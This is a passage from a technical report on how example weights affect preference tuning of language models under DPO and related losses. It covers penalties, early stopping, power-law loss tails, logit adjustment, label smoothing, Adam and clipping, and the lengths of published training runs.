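where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is equivalent to a limit on the total size of the parameter change, which all pairs have to share. DPO's own coefficient $\beta$ doesn't do this job, because a pair with a single label has no finite best margin at any $\beta$.

In the linear approximation, an isolated pair shows how much difference a penalty makes. Let $k$ be the squared length of the pair's feature vector $\Phi_i$, and leave out any constant in front of the loss. Setting the derivative of the penalized DPO loss to zero gives

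$$m\,(1+e^m) = \frac{w k}{\mu}.$$

Early stopping limits margins in a similar way, by giving them less time to grow. The table compares stopping at rescaled time $s$ with using a penalty chosen so that $k/\mu = s$. The values are this report's own calculations, not published results.

| $k/\mu$ or $s$ | Penalty, weight 1 | Penalty, weight 10 | Stopping, weight 1 | Stopping, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
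| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 3.36 | 2.18 | 4.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 16.1 |

A weight of 10 raises the margin eight- or ninefold when the penalty is strong or training stops very early. When the penalty is weak or training stops late, it adds about 2 to a margin that is already above 11.

Zhai and colleagues prove that a weak penalty isn't enough to keep the weights effective in very wide networks. With squared loss and a linear model, the penalized solution does depend on the weights. But if a very wide network still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$ with the penalty in place, its output at any test input of bounded size differs from that of the unweighted, unpenalized network by at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A penalty therefore has to make the training fit noticeably worse before the weights can have much effect.

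IPO has a squared loss, so the isolated pair is easy to solve (again a derivation). Its margin is

$$m = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\mu/(2wk)}.$$

If $\mu/k = 0.02$, raising the weight from 1 to 10 increases the margin only from 0.495 to 0.4995. If $\mu/k = 20$, the same change increases it from 0.045 to 0.25. The strong penalty keeps the weight effective, but even the heavily weighted pair gets only halfway to its target.

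The constant in front of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ can be large when pairs nearly conflict. For a linear model, the difference at a test input with features of length 1 can be as large as the length of the vector of training errors divided by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between examples (derived here). For the two nearly opposite pairs in the earlier IPO example, $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, so the bound is ten times the length of the error vector. The weights can therefore still matter for some prompts even when the average training loss is small. The derivation also covers early stopping, because it uses only the size of the remaining errors and the fact that updates are combinations of the examples' features.

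For the logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers only the predicted class. If the penalized network's training loss stays below $\varepsilon$, the network predicts the same class as the unweighted maximum-margin solution on every test input that this solution classifies with enough confidence. The required confidence falls as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but only at the rate $1/\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. Since sampling also depends on the size of the log-odds, this theorem is less informative about preference tuning than the one for squared loss.

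A small experiment by Zhai and colleagues matched the squared-loss theory. They repeated their six-image comparison of ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO, this time adding a penalty to all three. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the training loss still went to zero and the three models converged to the same parameters. With a coefficient of 10, the loss stayed above zero and the models ended with different parameters.

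Keeping a weight effective doesn't necessarily make the model better. Xu, Ye and Ruan bound a network's error on the target distribution by the sum of two main terms. The first is the share of training examples with margins below a threshold, weighted by how common such examples are in the target distribution. The second increases with the difference between the training and target distributions and decreases as the threshold rises. A penalty or early stopping increases the influence of the weights, but it also changes the margins in both terms, so it can raise or lower the bound.

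Results with early stopping are mixed too. Zhai and colleagues point to studies of realistic distribution shifts in which weighting methods didn't significantly beat ordinary training even when researchers stopped training early. Choosing when to stop also requires validation data that represent the target. Some of the benefit of an early-stopped weighted model may therefore come from the validation data rather than the weights.

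### The tail of the loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the loss function for the disappearance of weights. The logistic loss falls exponentially once the margin is large. They replace this tail with one that falls as a power of the margin:

$$\ell(z) = \begin{cases}\ell_{\text{left}}(z) & \text{if } z < b,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{[z-(b-1)]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } z \ge b,\end{cases}$$

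where $z$ is the margin, $b$ is the point at which the tail starts and $\alpha > 0$ sets how fast it falls. The left part can be a rescaled logistic loss, for example, as long as the whole function is smooth, convex and decreasing.

On separable data, a linear classifier trained with this loss converges to the direction

$$\hat\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{(\theta\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot x_i > 0 \text{ for all } i,$$

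where $x_i$ again has its sign flipped for negative labels. The weights appear in this limit, and examples with larger weights tend to get larger margins.

The difference comes from how a weight affects an example in the tail of the loss. With an exponential tail, a weight only subtracts $\log w$ from the margin. With a power-law tail, it divides the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, which has the same proportional effect at a margin of 1,000 as at a margin of 10. Even examples that the model already fits well therefore continue to affect how the parameter vector's length is divided among examples.

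For isolated examples with features of equal length, we can derive from the formula that an example's final margin is proportional to $w^{1/(\alpha+2)}$, where $w$ is its weight. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the cube root of the weight, so a weight of 10 permanently makes the margin 2.15 times as large, and making it ten times as large requires a weight of 1,000.

This cube root also explains why Wang and colleagues' main theorem uses such large weights. The theorem concerns two classes, each a cluster of points, in a space with far more dimensions than there are examples. One class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, but the two are equally common in the test data. The standard importance weight for the rare class would be $\tau$, but the theorem uses a weight between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$ because the pull of the rare class grows only with the cube root of its weight.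 With such weights, the test error goes to zero as the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow, provided that the cluster centers move apart fast enough.

The logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin classifier whatever the weights, and this classifier does much worse in the same setting. Wang and colleagues prove that its test error is at least 1/8 once the imbalance is severe enough to pass a threshold, which depends on the number of examples, the number of dimensions and the length of the cluster centers. Above the threshold, the classifier largely ignores the rare class.

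They then tested the loss on two image tasks with ten random seeds each. The first was telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training and equal numbers in the test set. The second was recognizing hair color in 2% of the CelebA photographs, with a test set that balanced hair color and sex. The networks trained without other regularization until they fit every training example. The table gives average test accuracy with $\alpha = 1$. The early-stopping columns use the checkpoint with the best weighted validation accuracy.

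| Task and weights | Cross-entropy | Power-law tail | Cross-entropy, early stopping | Power-law tail, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 60.5% | 56.4% | not reported | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 57.8% | 60.4% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, standard to the power 1.5 | 57.4% | 63.0% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| CelebA, none | 79.6% | 78.5% | not reported | not reported |
| CelebA, standard | 79.3% | 80.7% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
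| CelebA, squared | 78.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

Weights didn't help the fully trained networks under cross-entropy (the logistic loss and its extension to more classes). They did help on both tasks under the loss with a power-law tail, and more extreme weights helped more. But early stopping with ordinary cross-entropy did about as well on CIFAR-10 as full training with the power-law loss, and better on CelebA.

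Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 9 points over weighted cross-entropy. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where tuning $\alpha$ and the exponent of the weights raised accuracy from 57.8% to 67.3%. Unweighted cross-entropy scored 60.5%, so the gain over not weighting was about 7 points. On CelebA, the tuned loss raised accuracy in the worst group from 43.1% to 53.3%. Discarding examples from the larger groups raised it to 72.1%, though results varied much more between runs.

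A power-law tail would keep weights effective in DPO as well, at least in the linear approximation, but the policy would move much further from its reference, which many developers want to prevent. Under plain gradient descent with $\alpha = 1$, an isolated pair's margin grows like $(3ws)^{1/3}$. By $s = 1{,}000{,}000$ it is about 144, compared with 14 under the logistic loss (calculated here).

### Changes inside the loss

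A weight multiplies an example's loss. An alternative is to add a constant to the margin, or scale it, before computing the loss. Research on imbalanced classes has studied both changes to the margin.

Logit adjustment, which Menon and colleagues introduced, is the main additive method. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that a classifier that has learned the right probabilities for the training mix can be adapted to a balanced mix by subtracting the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its score. Suppose 90% of the training images show cats and the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of being a cat, or odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by the 9-to-1 odds of a cat in the training data gives odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance.

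Menon and colleagues also proposed a version that puts the adjustment into the training loss. In the binary case, its loss has the form $\log(1+e^{-(m-a)})$, where the offset $a$ depends on the class. Once the margin is large,

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(m-a)}\big) \approx e^{a}\,e^{-m},$$

so the offset acts like a weight of $e^a$ and should wash out in the same way. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove that it does. On separable data, a linear classifier converges to the ordinary maximum-margin solution despite the offset. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, note that the version applied after training avoids this problem, since no further training takes place to undo it.

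A multiplier does change the limit. With the loss $\log(1+e^{-\kappa_i m_i})$, the maximum-margin constraint for example $i$ becomes $\kappa_i m_i \ge 1$, or $m_i \ge 1/\kappa_i$, so a larger multiplier leads to a smaller final margin. Early in training, a larger multiplier instead increases the margin, because $\kappa_i$ also multiplies the example's gradient. Kini and colleagues observed this reversal and suggested using the offset to help early in training and the multiplier to determine the limit. Behnia, Kini and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis of such losses to a simplified nonlinear model that treats each example's features as free parameters.

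A multiplier's effect depends on what it scales. Mor and Carmon compare scaling each class's score separately with scaling the whole difference between scores. With two classes, scaling the scores separately doesn't change the limit of training. With three or more, it can prevent the classifier from fitting separable training data, while scaling the whole difference always allows a perfect fit. A per-pair $\beta$ in DPO scales the whole difference between two responses, so it belongs with the second method.

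Training doesn't always go far enough for the limits to matter. Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison trained every method until it fit the data perfectly. The loss with an additive offset reached 66.9% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for plain cross-entropy. The best offset was about 6.9 (three times the logarithm of the imbalance), which late in training is equivalent to a weight of 1,000. Scaling the scores separately gave 60.2%, no better than plain cross-entropy, as Mor and Carmon's result for two classes would suggest. Combining the offset and the scaling gave 69.3%, but only after a wider search for good settings.

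The same reasoning gives predictions for DPO, derived here for an isolated pair under plain gradient descent rather than taken from published results. With an offset $a_i$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m_i - a_i)$. With a per-pair $\beta_i$, it is $-\log\sigma(\beta_i h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the change in the log-probability ratio since the start of training. The table gives $h_i$ for an ordinary pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and for three modified pairs at the same moments in training, measured in the ordinary pair's rescaled time $s$.

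| Time $s$ | Ordinary pair | Weight of 10 | Offset of 2.3 | $\beta_i = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 21.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 92 | 92 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 138 | 161 | 161 | 53 |

An offset of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ eventually has the same effect as a weight of 10 but never produces a gradient ten times as large, so it may be the safer choice when large weights make training unstable. The margin of a pair with the offset stays about 23 units of log-probability above an ordinary pair's, and this lead becomes relatively less important as the margins grow. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane make the same point about Llama 2's preference loss, which used a per-example offset based on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response. Even with the offset, the loss pushes the margin up at every value, so the margin grows without bound.

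The larger $\beta_i$ makes the pair move faster at first and slower later. By $s \approx 3$, both pairs have moved about 11 units. In the limit, the pair with $\beta_i = 0.3$ moves a third as far as the ordinary one. A developer who raises $\beta$ on trusted pairs to emphasize them would therefore succeed in a short training run, but in a long one those pairs would move less than the others. The long-run result is closer to the original purpose of $\beta$, which is to penalize moving away from the reference policy.

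IPO behaves differently because its squared loss has a finite target. An offset moves the target margin from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12 + a_i$, and a per-pair $\beta_i$ sets the target log-ratio to $1/(2\beta_i)$, which is 5 for $\beta_i = 0.1$ and 1.7 for $\beta_i = 0.3$. If the model can fit all the targets, both changes have a permanent effect, while the effect of an ordinary weight disappears.

### Noisy and smoothed labels

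DPO also gets a finite target when a pair's labels disagree. If random errors flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, less than half, the average push on the margin is $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$, which is zero at

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane prove that flipped labels keep DPO's margin finite, though they state the result for the margin divided by $\beta$. Without that division, the margin stops growing at 2.9 when 5% of labels are flipped and at 1.4 when 20% are. IPO's target margin is finite even without noise, so flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels only lowers it, from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)$.

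The proof averages over the label noise, as if each pair came with both labels in the right proportions. When each pair has only one label, a model can memorize the wrong labels, as Byrd and Lipton's networks did, and then there is no finite target.

In the experiments, noise sharply reduced the margins. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane measured final log-probability ratios of 1,041 without noise and 114, 97 and 64 with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped. For $\beta = 0.1$, the formula predicts 29, 22 and 14. To close the gap, they replace $\beta$ with a smaller effective value, fitted to the run without noise, which gives 130, 97 and 61. These predictions match the data fairly well, but the replacement lacks a clear justification, since changing the speed of training can't move the point at which the average push is zero. Partial memorization of the flipped labels could also explain the gap.

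Label smoothing builds the disagreement into the loss by counting each pair as $1-\varepsilon$ of a label for the chosen response and $\varepsilon$ of a label for the rejected one. The log-ratio therefore keeps a finite target even if the model memorizes the pairs. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane tested label smoothing with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and averages log-probabilities over a response's tokens. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 0.2, the final log-ratio fell steadily from 1,605 to 341. Every value was more than 20 times what the formula predicts. Different units may explain part of the gap, since the theory defines the log-ratio for whole responses and SimPO's loss uses averages per token.

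A finite target doesn't by itself keep a weight effective. A label-independent weight multiplies the whole push, $w\,[\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon]$, and the push is still zero at the same margin. For an isolated pair with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, weights of 1 and 10 give margins of 0.4 and 1.9 at $s = 1$, but by $s = 100$ the two margins differ by only about 0.01. Without smoothing, the gap would have stayed at about 2.3 forever. Label smoothing can therefore erase a weight's effect *more* completely than ordinary DPO does. (These are calculations made here.)

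A label-dependent weight can move the smoothed or noisy target by changing the balance between the two labels. For example, if 10% of labels are flipped and a method gives exactly those labels half the usual weight, the target rises from 2.2 to 2.9. A label-independent weight has a lasting effect on the target only when pairs that share parameters conflict.

Smoothing also had mixed effects on the quality of the tuned models. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow explicit instructions. Adding smoothing to SimPO raised scores by an average of 1.1 points, but adding it to DPO lowered all three models' scores, by an average of 1.0 point.

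## How far do real preference-tuning runs get?

Most published DPO runs last one to three epochs, often no more than a couple of thousand parameter updates. In runs that short, margins can stay small enough that an example's effect is almost proportional to its weight. But the number of epochs is a poor guide to how far a run gets, because learning rates differ between recipes by a factor of several hundred.

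### Typical settings

The largest recent open recipes train for one epoch, a single pass through the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes three such runs, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the settings of one of them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) also trained every DPO model for one epoch. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used two epochs and the first *OLMo* (2024) used three, both with $\beta = 0.1$ and a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model for one epoch.

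Academic experiments often use far fewer pairs. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) tunes models on one set of preferences after another, with between 58 and 875 updates per stage.

| Run | Pairs | Updates | $\beta$ | Peak learning rate | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Thinking | 150,000 | 1,170 | 5 (per token) | $8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.00005 |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B Thinking | 200,000 | 1,560 | 5 (per token) | $7\times10^{-8}$ | 0.00005 |
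| *Olmo 3*, 7B Instruct | 260,000 | 2,030 | 5 (per token) | $1\times10^{-6}$ | 0.001 |
| *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, HH-RLHF | 9,000 | 281 | 0.3 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.007 |
| *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, UltraFeedback | 7,000 | 875 | 0.3 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.02 |

All five runs last one epoch. The last column is the sum of the learning rate over all updates, calculated for this report from the published schedules. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so the sum is a rough cap on how far a parameter can move. The run on the smallest dataset in the table has the largest sum. The comparison is crude because it ignores differences between the models and in which parameters each run trains.

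The $\beta$ of 5 is effectively much smaller because *Olmo 3* divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length in tokens. For two responses of 500 tokens, this is the same as ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.01$, and for two responses of 50 tokens, it is the same as $\beta = 0.1$. The effective $\beta$ in these runs therefore depends on the lengths of the responses in each pair.

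Developers keep runs short because more training can make the model worse. The Olmo 3 developers found that performance rose with training and then fell, at a point that depended on the task. On narrow tasks, performance can keep improving for longer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) got its best DPO results after three epochs, and a fourth lowered validation performance by half a percentage point. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), accuracy leveled off at the fourth epoch for one 14-billion-parameter model and the fifth for another.

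Developers can't use the training loss to decide where to stop, either. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They scored each choice of settings from 0 (the best in the grid) to 1 (the worst). Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss gave an average score of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, worse than the middle of the range.

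The settings also mattered a lot. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best run would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst runs were worse than the model DPO started from. A researcher who adds weights but keeps a learning rate tuned for unweighted training could easily mistake the effect of a badly chosen learning rate for an effect of the weights.

### The first steps

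Every margin starts at zero, so DPO's built-in factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ starts at one half for every pair. While the margins stay close to zero and the feature vectors $\Phi_i$ barely change, gradient descent adds nearly the same sum at every step. After $T$ steps on $N$ pairs with learning rate $\eta$, the parameters have changed by

$$\Delta\theta(T) \;\approx\; \frac{\eta T}{2N}\sum_{i} w_i\,\Phi_i ,$$

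and the margin of any pair $j$, whether or not it is in the training data, is

$$m_j(T) \;\approx\; \frac{\eta T}{2N}\sum_{i} w_i\;\Phi_j\cdot\Phi_i .$$

This result was derived for this report. Without the weights, it is the small-margin case of an equation that Im and Li (2024) derive for one-token responses in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*. With small batches, it holds on average.

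In this approximation, doubling a pair's weight doubles its contribution to every margin, including its own. In the earlier example of 90% chat and 10% code, the unweighted update is 90% chat gradient and 10% code gradient. Importance weights of 0.56 for chat and 5 for code make the split even, as a developer would want. At this stage, it doesn't matter whether a weight would change the ideal solution.

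The approximation slowly breaks down as margins grow. The built-in factor is 0.45 at a margin of 0.2, 0.40 at 0.4 and 0.27 at 1. For an isolated pair with weight $w$ at rescaled time $s$, expanding the exact solution gives

$$m \;\approx\; \frac{ws}{2} - \frac{(ws)^2}{16} .$$

When $ws = 1$, the second term reduces the first by an eighth. Heavily weighted pairs reach that point sooner, so the approximation fails for them first.

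A run's loss curve roughly indicates how far training has progressed. The unweighted DPO loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. If all pairs had the same margin, a loss of 0.60 would correspond to a margin of 0.2, a loss of 0.30 to a margin of about 1, and a loss of 0.10 to a margin of about 2.2.

A small margin can come with a large change in behavior. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.2 means the log-odds between the two responses have shifted by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7. With $\beta = 0.01$, a value in Mahadik and colleagues' grid, the same margin means a shift of 20, which multiplies the odds by nearly 500 million. A small $\beta$ can therefore keep the weights in their proportional stage while the policy changes greatly.

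The choice between DPO and IPO matters little at first. At a margin of zero, IPO's gradient factor has size 1 for every pair and DPO's has size ½, so with the same weights both gradients start in the same direction. The two losses' very different long-run limits matter only once the margins have grown.

### What Adam and clipping do to a weight

Multiplying every weight by the same factor hardly changes Adam's steps. Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so the factor cancels. Relative weights still count, mainly where pairs disagree. Suppose the chat pairs have an average gradient of $+1$ for some parameter and the code pairs have one of $-2$. With a 90:10 mix the total is $+0.7$, and with even weighting it is $-0.5$, so the weights reverse the direction in which the parameter moves. If the code gradient were $+2$ instead,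 full-batch Adam would take almost the same step with or without the weights. (These examples are this report's own, as are the calculations in the rest of this subsection.)

Adam also dampens the effect of a single heavy batch. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1, and then a batch with a heavily weighted pair produces a gradient of 10. Plain gradient descent would then take a step ten times the usual size. With the Adam coefficients in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (0.9 and 0.99), the step is 1.35 times the usual size. With those in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (0.9 and 0.95), it is 0.78 times the usual size, because the running average of squared gradients reacts faster.

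Gradient clipping weakens large weights further. If a batch's gradient is longer than a set limit, clipping scales the whole gradient down to that limit, including the contributions of the other pairs in the batch. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* uses a limit of 1.0, with batches of 32 pairs for HH-RLHF and 8 for UltraFeedback. The first *OLMo* turns clipping off.

Suppose the gradients in a batch are equally long and at right angles to each other, and their combined gradient exceeds the clipping limit with or without the weight. In a batch of 32, giving one pair a weight of 10 multiplies its contribution by only 4.9 and halves each of the others. In a batch of 8, the weighted pair's contribution grows 2.7-fold and the others lose almost three quarters. In a batch of one, clipping cancels the weight completely. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used batches of one to tune a GPT-4.1 mini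 model on 438 pairs for three epochs.

Clipping also makes the overall scale of the weights matter again. Multiplying all weights by ten pushes more batches over the clipping limit, which makes the batches' influence more equal. For a fair comparison, researchers should therefore rescale the weights to an average of 1 and report how often clipping occurs.

### Which preferences come first

Even when all pairs have equal weight, the model learns some faster than others. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied this with statements that express personality traits or opinions, such as agreeableness or support for utilitarianism. For each trait, they trained Llama 2 7B with DPO to answer "Yes" to 500 statements that fit the trait and "No" to 500 that don't. They call a trait more distinguishable the further apart the two groups of statements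 are in the model's internal representation.

Loss fell faster for more distinguishable traits, both when Im and Li trained only the last layer and when they trained the whole model for one epoch. The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B. In the last-layer runs, the parameters' distance from their starting point grew linearly with the number of steps, as the early-training approximation predicts.

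When a model is trained on several traits in one run, the first update is proportional to the average of the vectors $b_k$, where $b_k$ is the difference between the mean representations of trait $k$'s two groups of statements. The initial progress on trait $k$ is proportional to the inner product of $b_k$ with that average. If two traits have vectors at right angles and one vector is three times as long as the other, the trait with the longer vector initially improves nine times as fast. A weight of 9 on every example of the other trait would make the initial speeds equal (derived here by adding weights to Im and Li's formula).

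Studies with ordinary responses found similar differences. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) built six datasets by pairing the highest-reward response to each prompt with responses of various lower rewards. Training loss fell furthest when the gap in reward was largest, and stalled when the two responses were nearly as good as each other. But intermediate gaps produced better models than the largest gap did. *DA-DPO* (2026) found that standard DPO over-optimizes the easier pairs when tuning a model that takes images as well as text.

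Early in a run, giving hard pairs more weight can offset the tendency to learn easy pairs first. In a longer run, DPO's built-in factor partly offsets it without added weights, because the factor shrinks for easy pairs first.

### How unevenly the push accumulates

Sasaki and Sato measured this shift by adding up each pair's factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ over all training steps, without added weights. The table gives the share of the total that came from the top tenth of pairs. An even split would give 10%.

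| Model (1,000 pairs) | First measurement | Second measurement | Third measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% (epoch 1) | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% (epoch 1) | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.8% (epoch 1) | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral 7B | 11.2% (epoch 1) | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

The two larger models became as uneven in two or three epochs as GPT-2 did in a thousand. They were also trained on a different dataset, UltraFeedback instead of HH-RLHF, so model size may not be the only cause.

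An even split after one epoch doesn't prove that margins were still small, because margins that grow at the same speed also keep the split even. The jump in the second epoch suggests that something had already changed. Since $\sigma$ never exceeds 1, a running total could become so uneven within one more epoch only if the average factor during the first epoch was below about 0.2, far less than its starting value of 0.5 (calculated here, assuming equal steps per epoch). Either the margins grew quickly and evenly during the first epoch, or the published shares count each epoch separately, in which case the first epoch could well have stayed in the proportional stage.

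These runs also train for three epochs on 1,000 pairs, so the model sees each pair three times. The shortest Olmo 3 run makes a single pass through 150,000 pairs, which is 50 times as many presentations. The measurements therefore don't show how uneven the push becomes in a run like that.

Final margins vary just as much. In GPT-2 Medium, trained on 100 pairs, the average gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses was 11.7 after one epoch, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average margin would have grown by about 12 between the first epoch and the last. The Qwen3-8B run by Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane reached a margin of about 154 in only 2,000 steps with an effective batch size of 4.

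### Why tuned models still rank pairs wrongly

A model can give the rejected response the higher probability even when the pair's margin is positive. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* defines ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability, and reports values below 60% for well-known tuned models on most common preference datasets. On one validation set, four such models scored 40–42%, whereas perfect optimization with typical values of $\beta$ would have given 93–99%. Dividing log-probabilities by response length raised the models' scores only to 53–54%.

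The same study also tracked how a 2.8-billion-parameter model ranked its training pairs over five epochs on HH-RLHF. When its validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly, although the margins of those pairs had been rising.

According to the study, if the reference policy favors the rejected response by $c$ units of log-probability, the margin has to reach $\beta c$ before the ranking changes. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, the margin has to reach 1, where the loss on the pair is 0.31. With $c = 50$, it has to reach 5, where the loss is below 0.007. Gaps this large are easily possible because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens.

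Weights can make a difference here. If an isolated pair with a weight of 1 ends a run at a margin of 0.2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the run corrects an initial error of up to 2 units. A weight of 10 would have brought the margin to about 1.35 in the same time, enough to correct an error of 13 units (calculated here assuming plain gradient descent).

More recent models still show low accuracy. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane report preference accuracies of 45% to 55% on UltraFeedback for three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters after DPO. They seem to have compared probabilities directly, since a measure based on margins should be above 50% after successful training.

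Higher ranking accuracy isn't always better, though. During a single epoch of DPO, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's ranking accuracy and its win rate against another model's responses rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Developers therefore have a reason to stop training long before the model ranks its training pairs correctly.

### Disagreement and separability

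Wrong rankings don't show that a dataset is inseparable, because separability depends on margins. A dataset is inseparable if, for example, it contains the same pair twice with opposite labels. Common datasets rarely show such contradictions because, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out, the vast majority either use one rater per pair or publish only the combined verdict. With one label per pair and far more parameters than pairs, a large model can probably give every pair a positive margin, however arbitrary the labels are. Sasaki and Sato's analysis of GPT-2 is consistent with this, but it covers only 100 pairs.

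Hidden disagreement has a different effect in a short run. If judges prefer one kind of response 70% of the time across 1,000 prompts with nearly identical feature vectors, about 700 labels push one way and 300 the other, so the early update is 40% as large as with unanimous labels (derived here). The model learns the majority preference first. To fit the other 300 labels, it would have to use the small differences between prompts, which takes much longer.

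*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports a similar pattern when groups of people had different preferences. During DPO training, margins on test examples with majority preferences rose, while those on minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling. Because these are test margins, they don't show whether the model could eventually have fitted both groups' preferences in the training data, but they do show that stopping training early favors the majority.

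### Which theorems describe such runs?

The maximum-margin theorem is of little use for predicting the result of a one-epoch run that ends with small margins, because it describes a stage when margins far exceed the logarithms of the weights (2.3 for a weight of 10). Knowing that the weights don't change the ideal solution is no more useful, since the run ends before each pair's margin reaches its target, and the weights determine how far the margin has moved by then.

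IPO's limit applies only to runs that come close to their target margin. Some but not all of the IPO runs by Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane did. The theorems about conflicting pairs also apply only if training lasts long enough for the opposing pushes to balance.

Im and Li's generalization theory is closer to practice. It covers a finite number of gradient steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Under assumptions about how the examples cluster, they prove that all training margins become positive within those steps and that the model will probably choose correctly on new examples from the same clusters. Their theory has no added weights, but fixed weights would enter its margin equation just as they enter the early-training approximation.

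Runs with very large margins, such as Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane's DPO runs, fit the long-run theory better, though they use Adam and a nonlinear network, which the proofs don't cover. Many runs of two or three epochs probably fall between the early and late stages, where no simple formula applies. Developers can check which stage a run has reached by recording the margins of similar pairs with different weights. If a pair with a weight of 10 has almost ten times the margin of its unweighted counterpart, the run is still in the early, proportional stage. If both margins are large and differ by only about 2, the run has reached the late stage.

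## Do weights that correct for off-policy data change the tuned model?

Many preference datasets contain responses that other models wrote. UltraFeedback's come from systems such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so a Mistral model tuned on them spends much of its training on text it would rarely produce. It may learn to rank those responses without correcting the errors in its own. Developers could collect new responses and labels from the model as it changes, but that costs much more. Several methods try to get the same benefit by giving more weight to the existing pairs that most resemble the model's own output. These weights change the tuned model in runs of ordinary length, but the evidence that they work by correcting the mismatch between the data and the model's output is weaker.

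### How WPO sets its weights

WPO's ideal weight for a pair is the product of the two responses' probabilities under the current policy. Zhou and colleagues change this weight in two ways to make it usable.

They first replace the probability of a whole response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities,

$$w(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A pair's weight is $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$. If one response of 300 tokens is $e^{60}$ times less likely than another of the same length, its weight is only 18% lower (calculated here). WPO's weights are therefore far more equal than the ideal ones.

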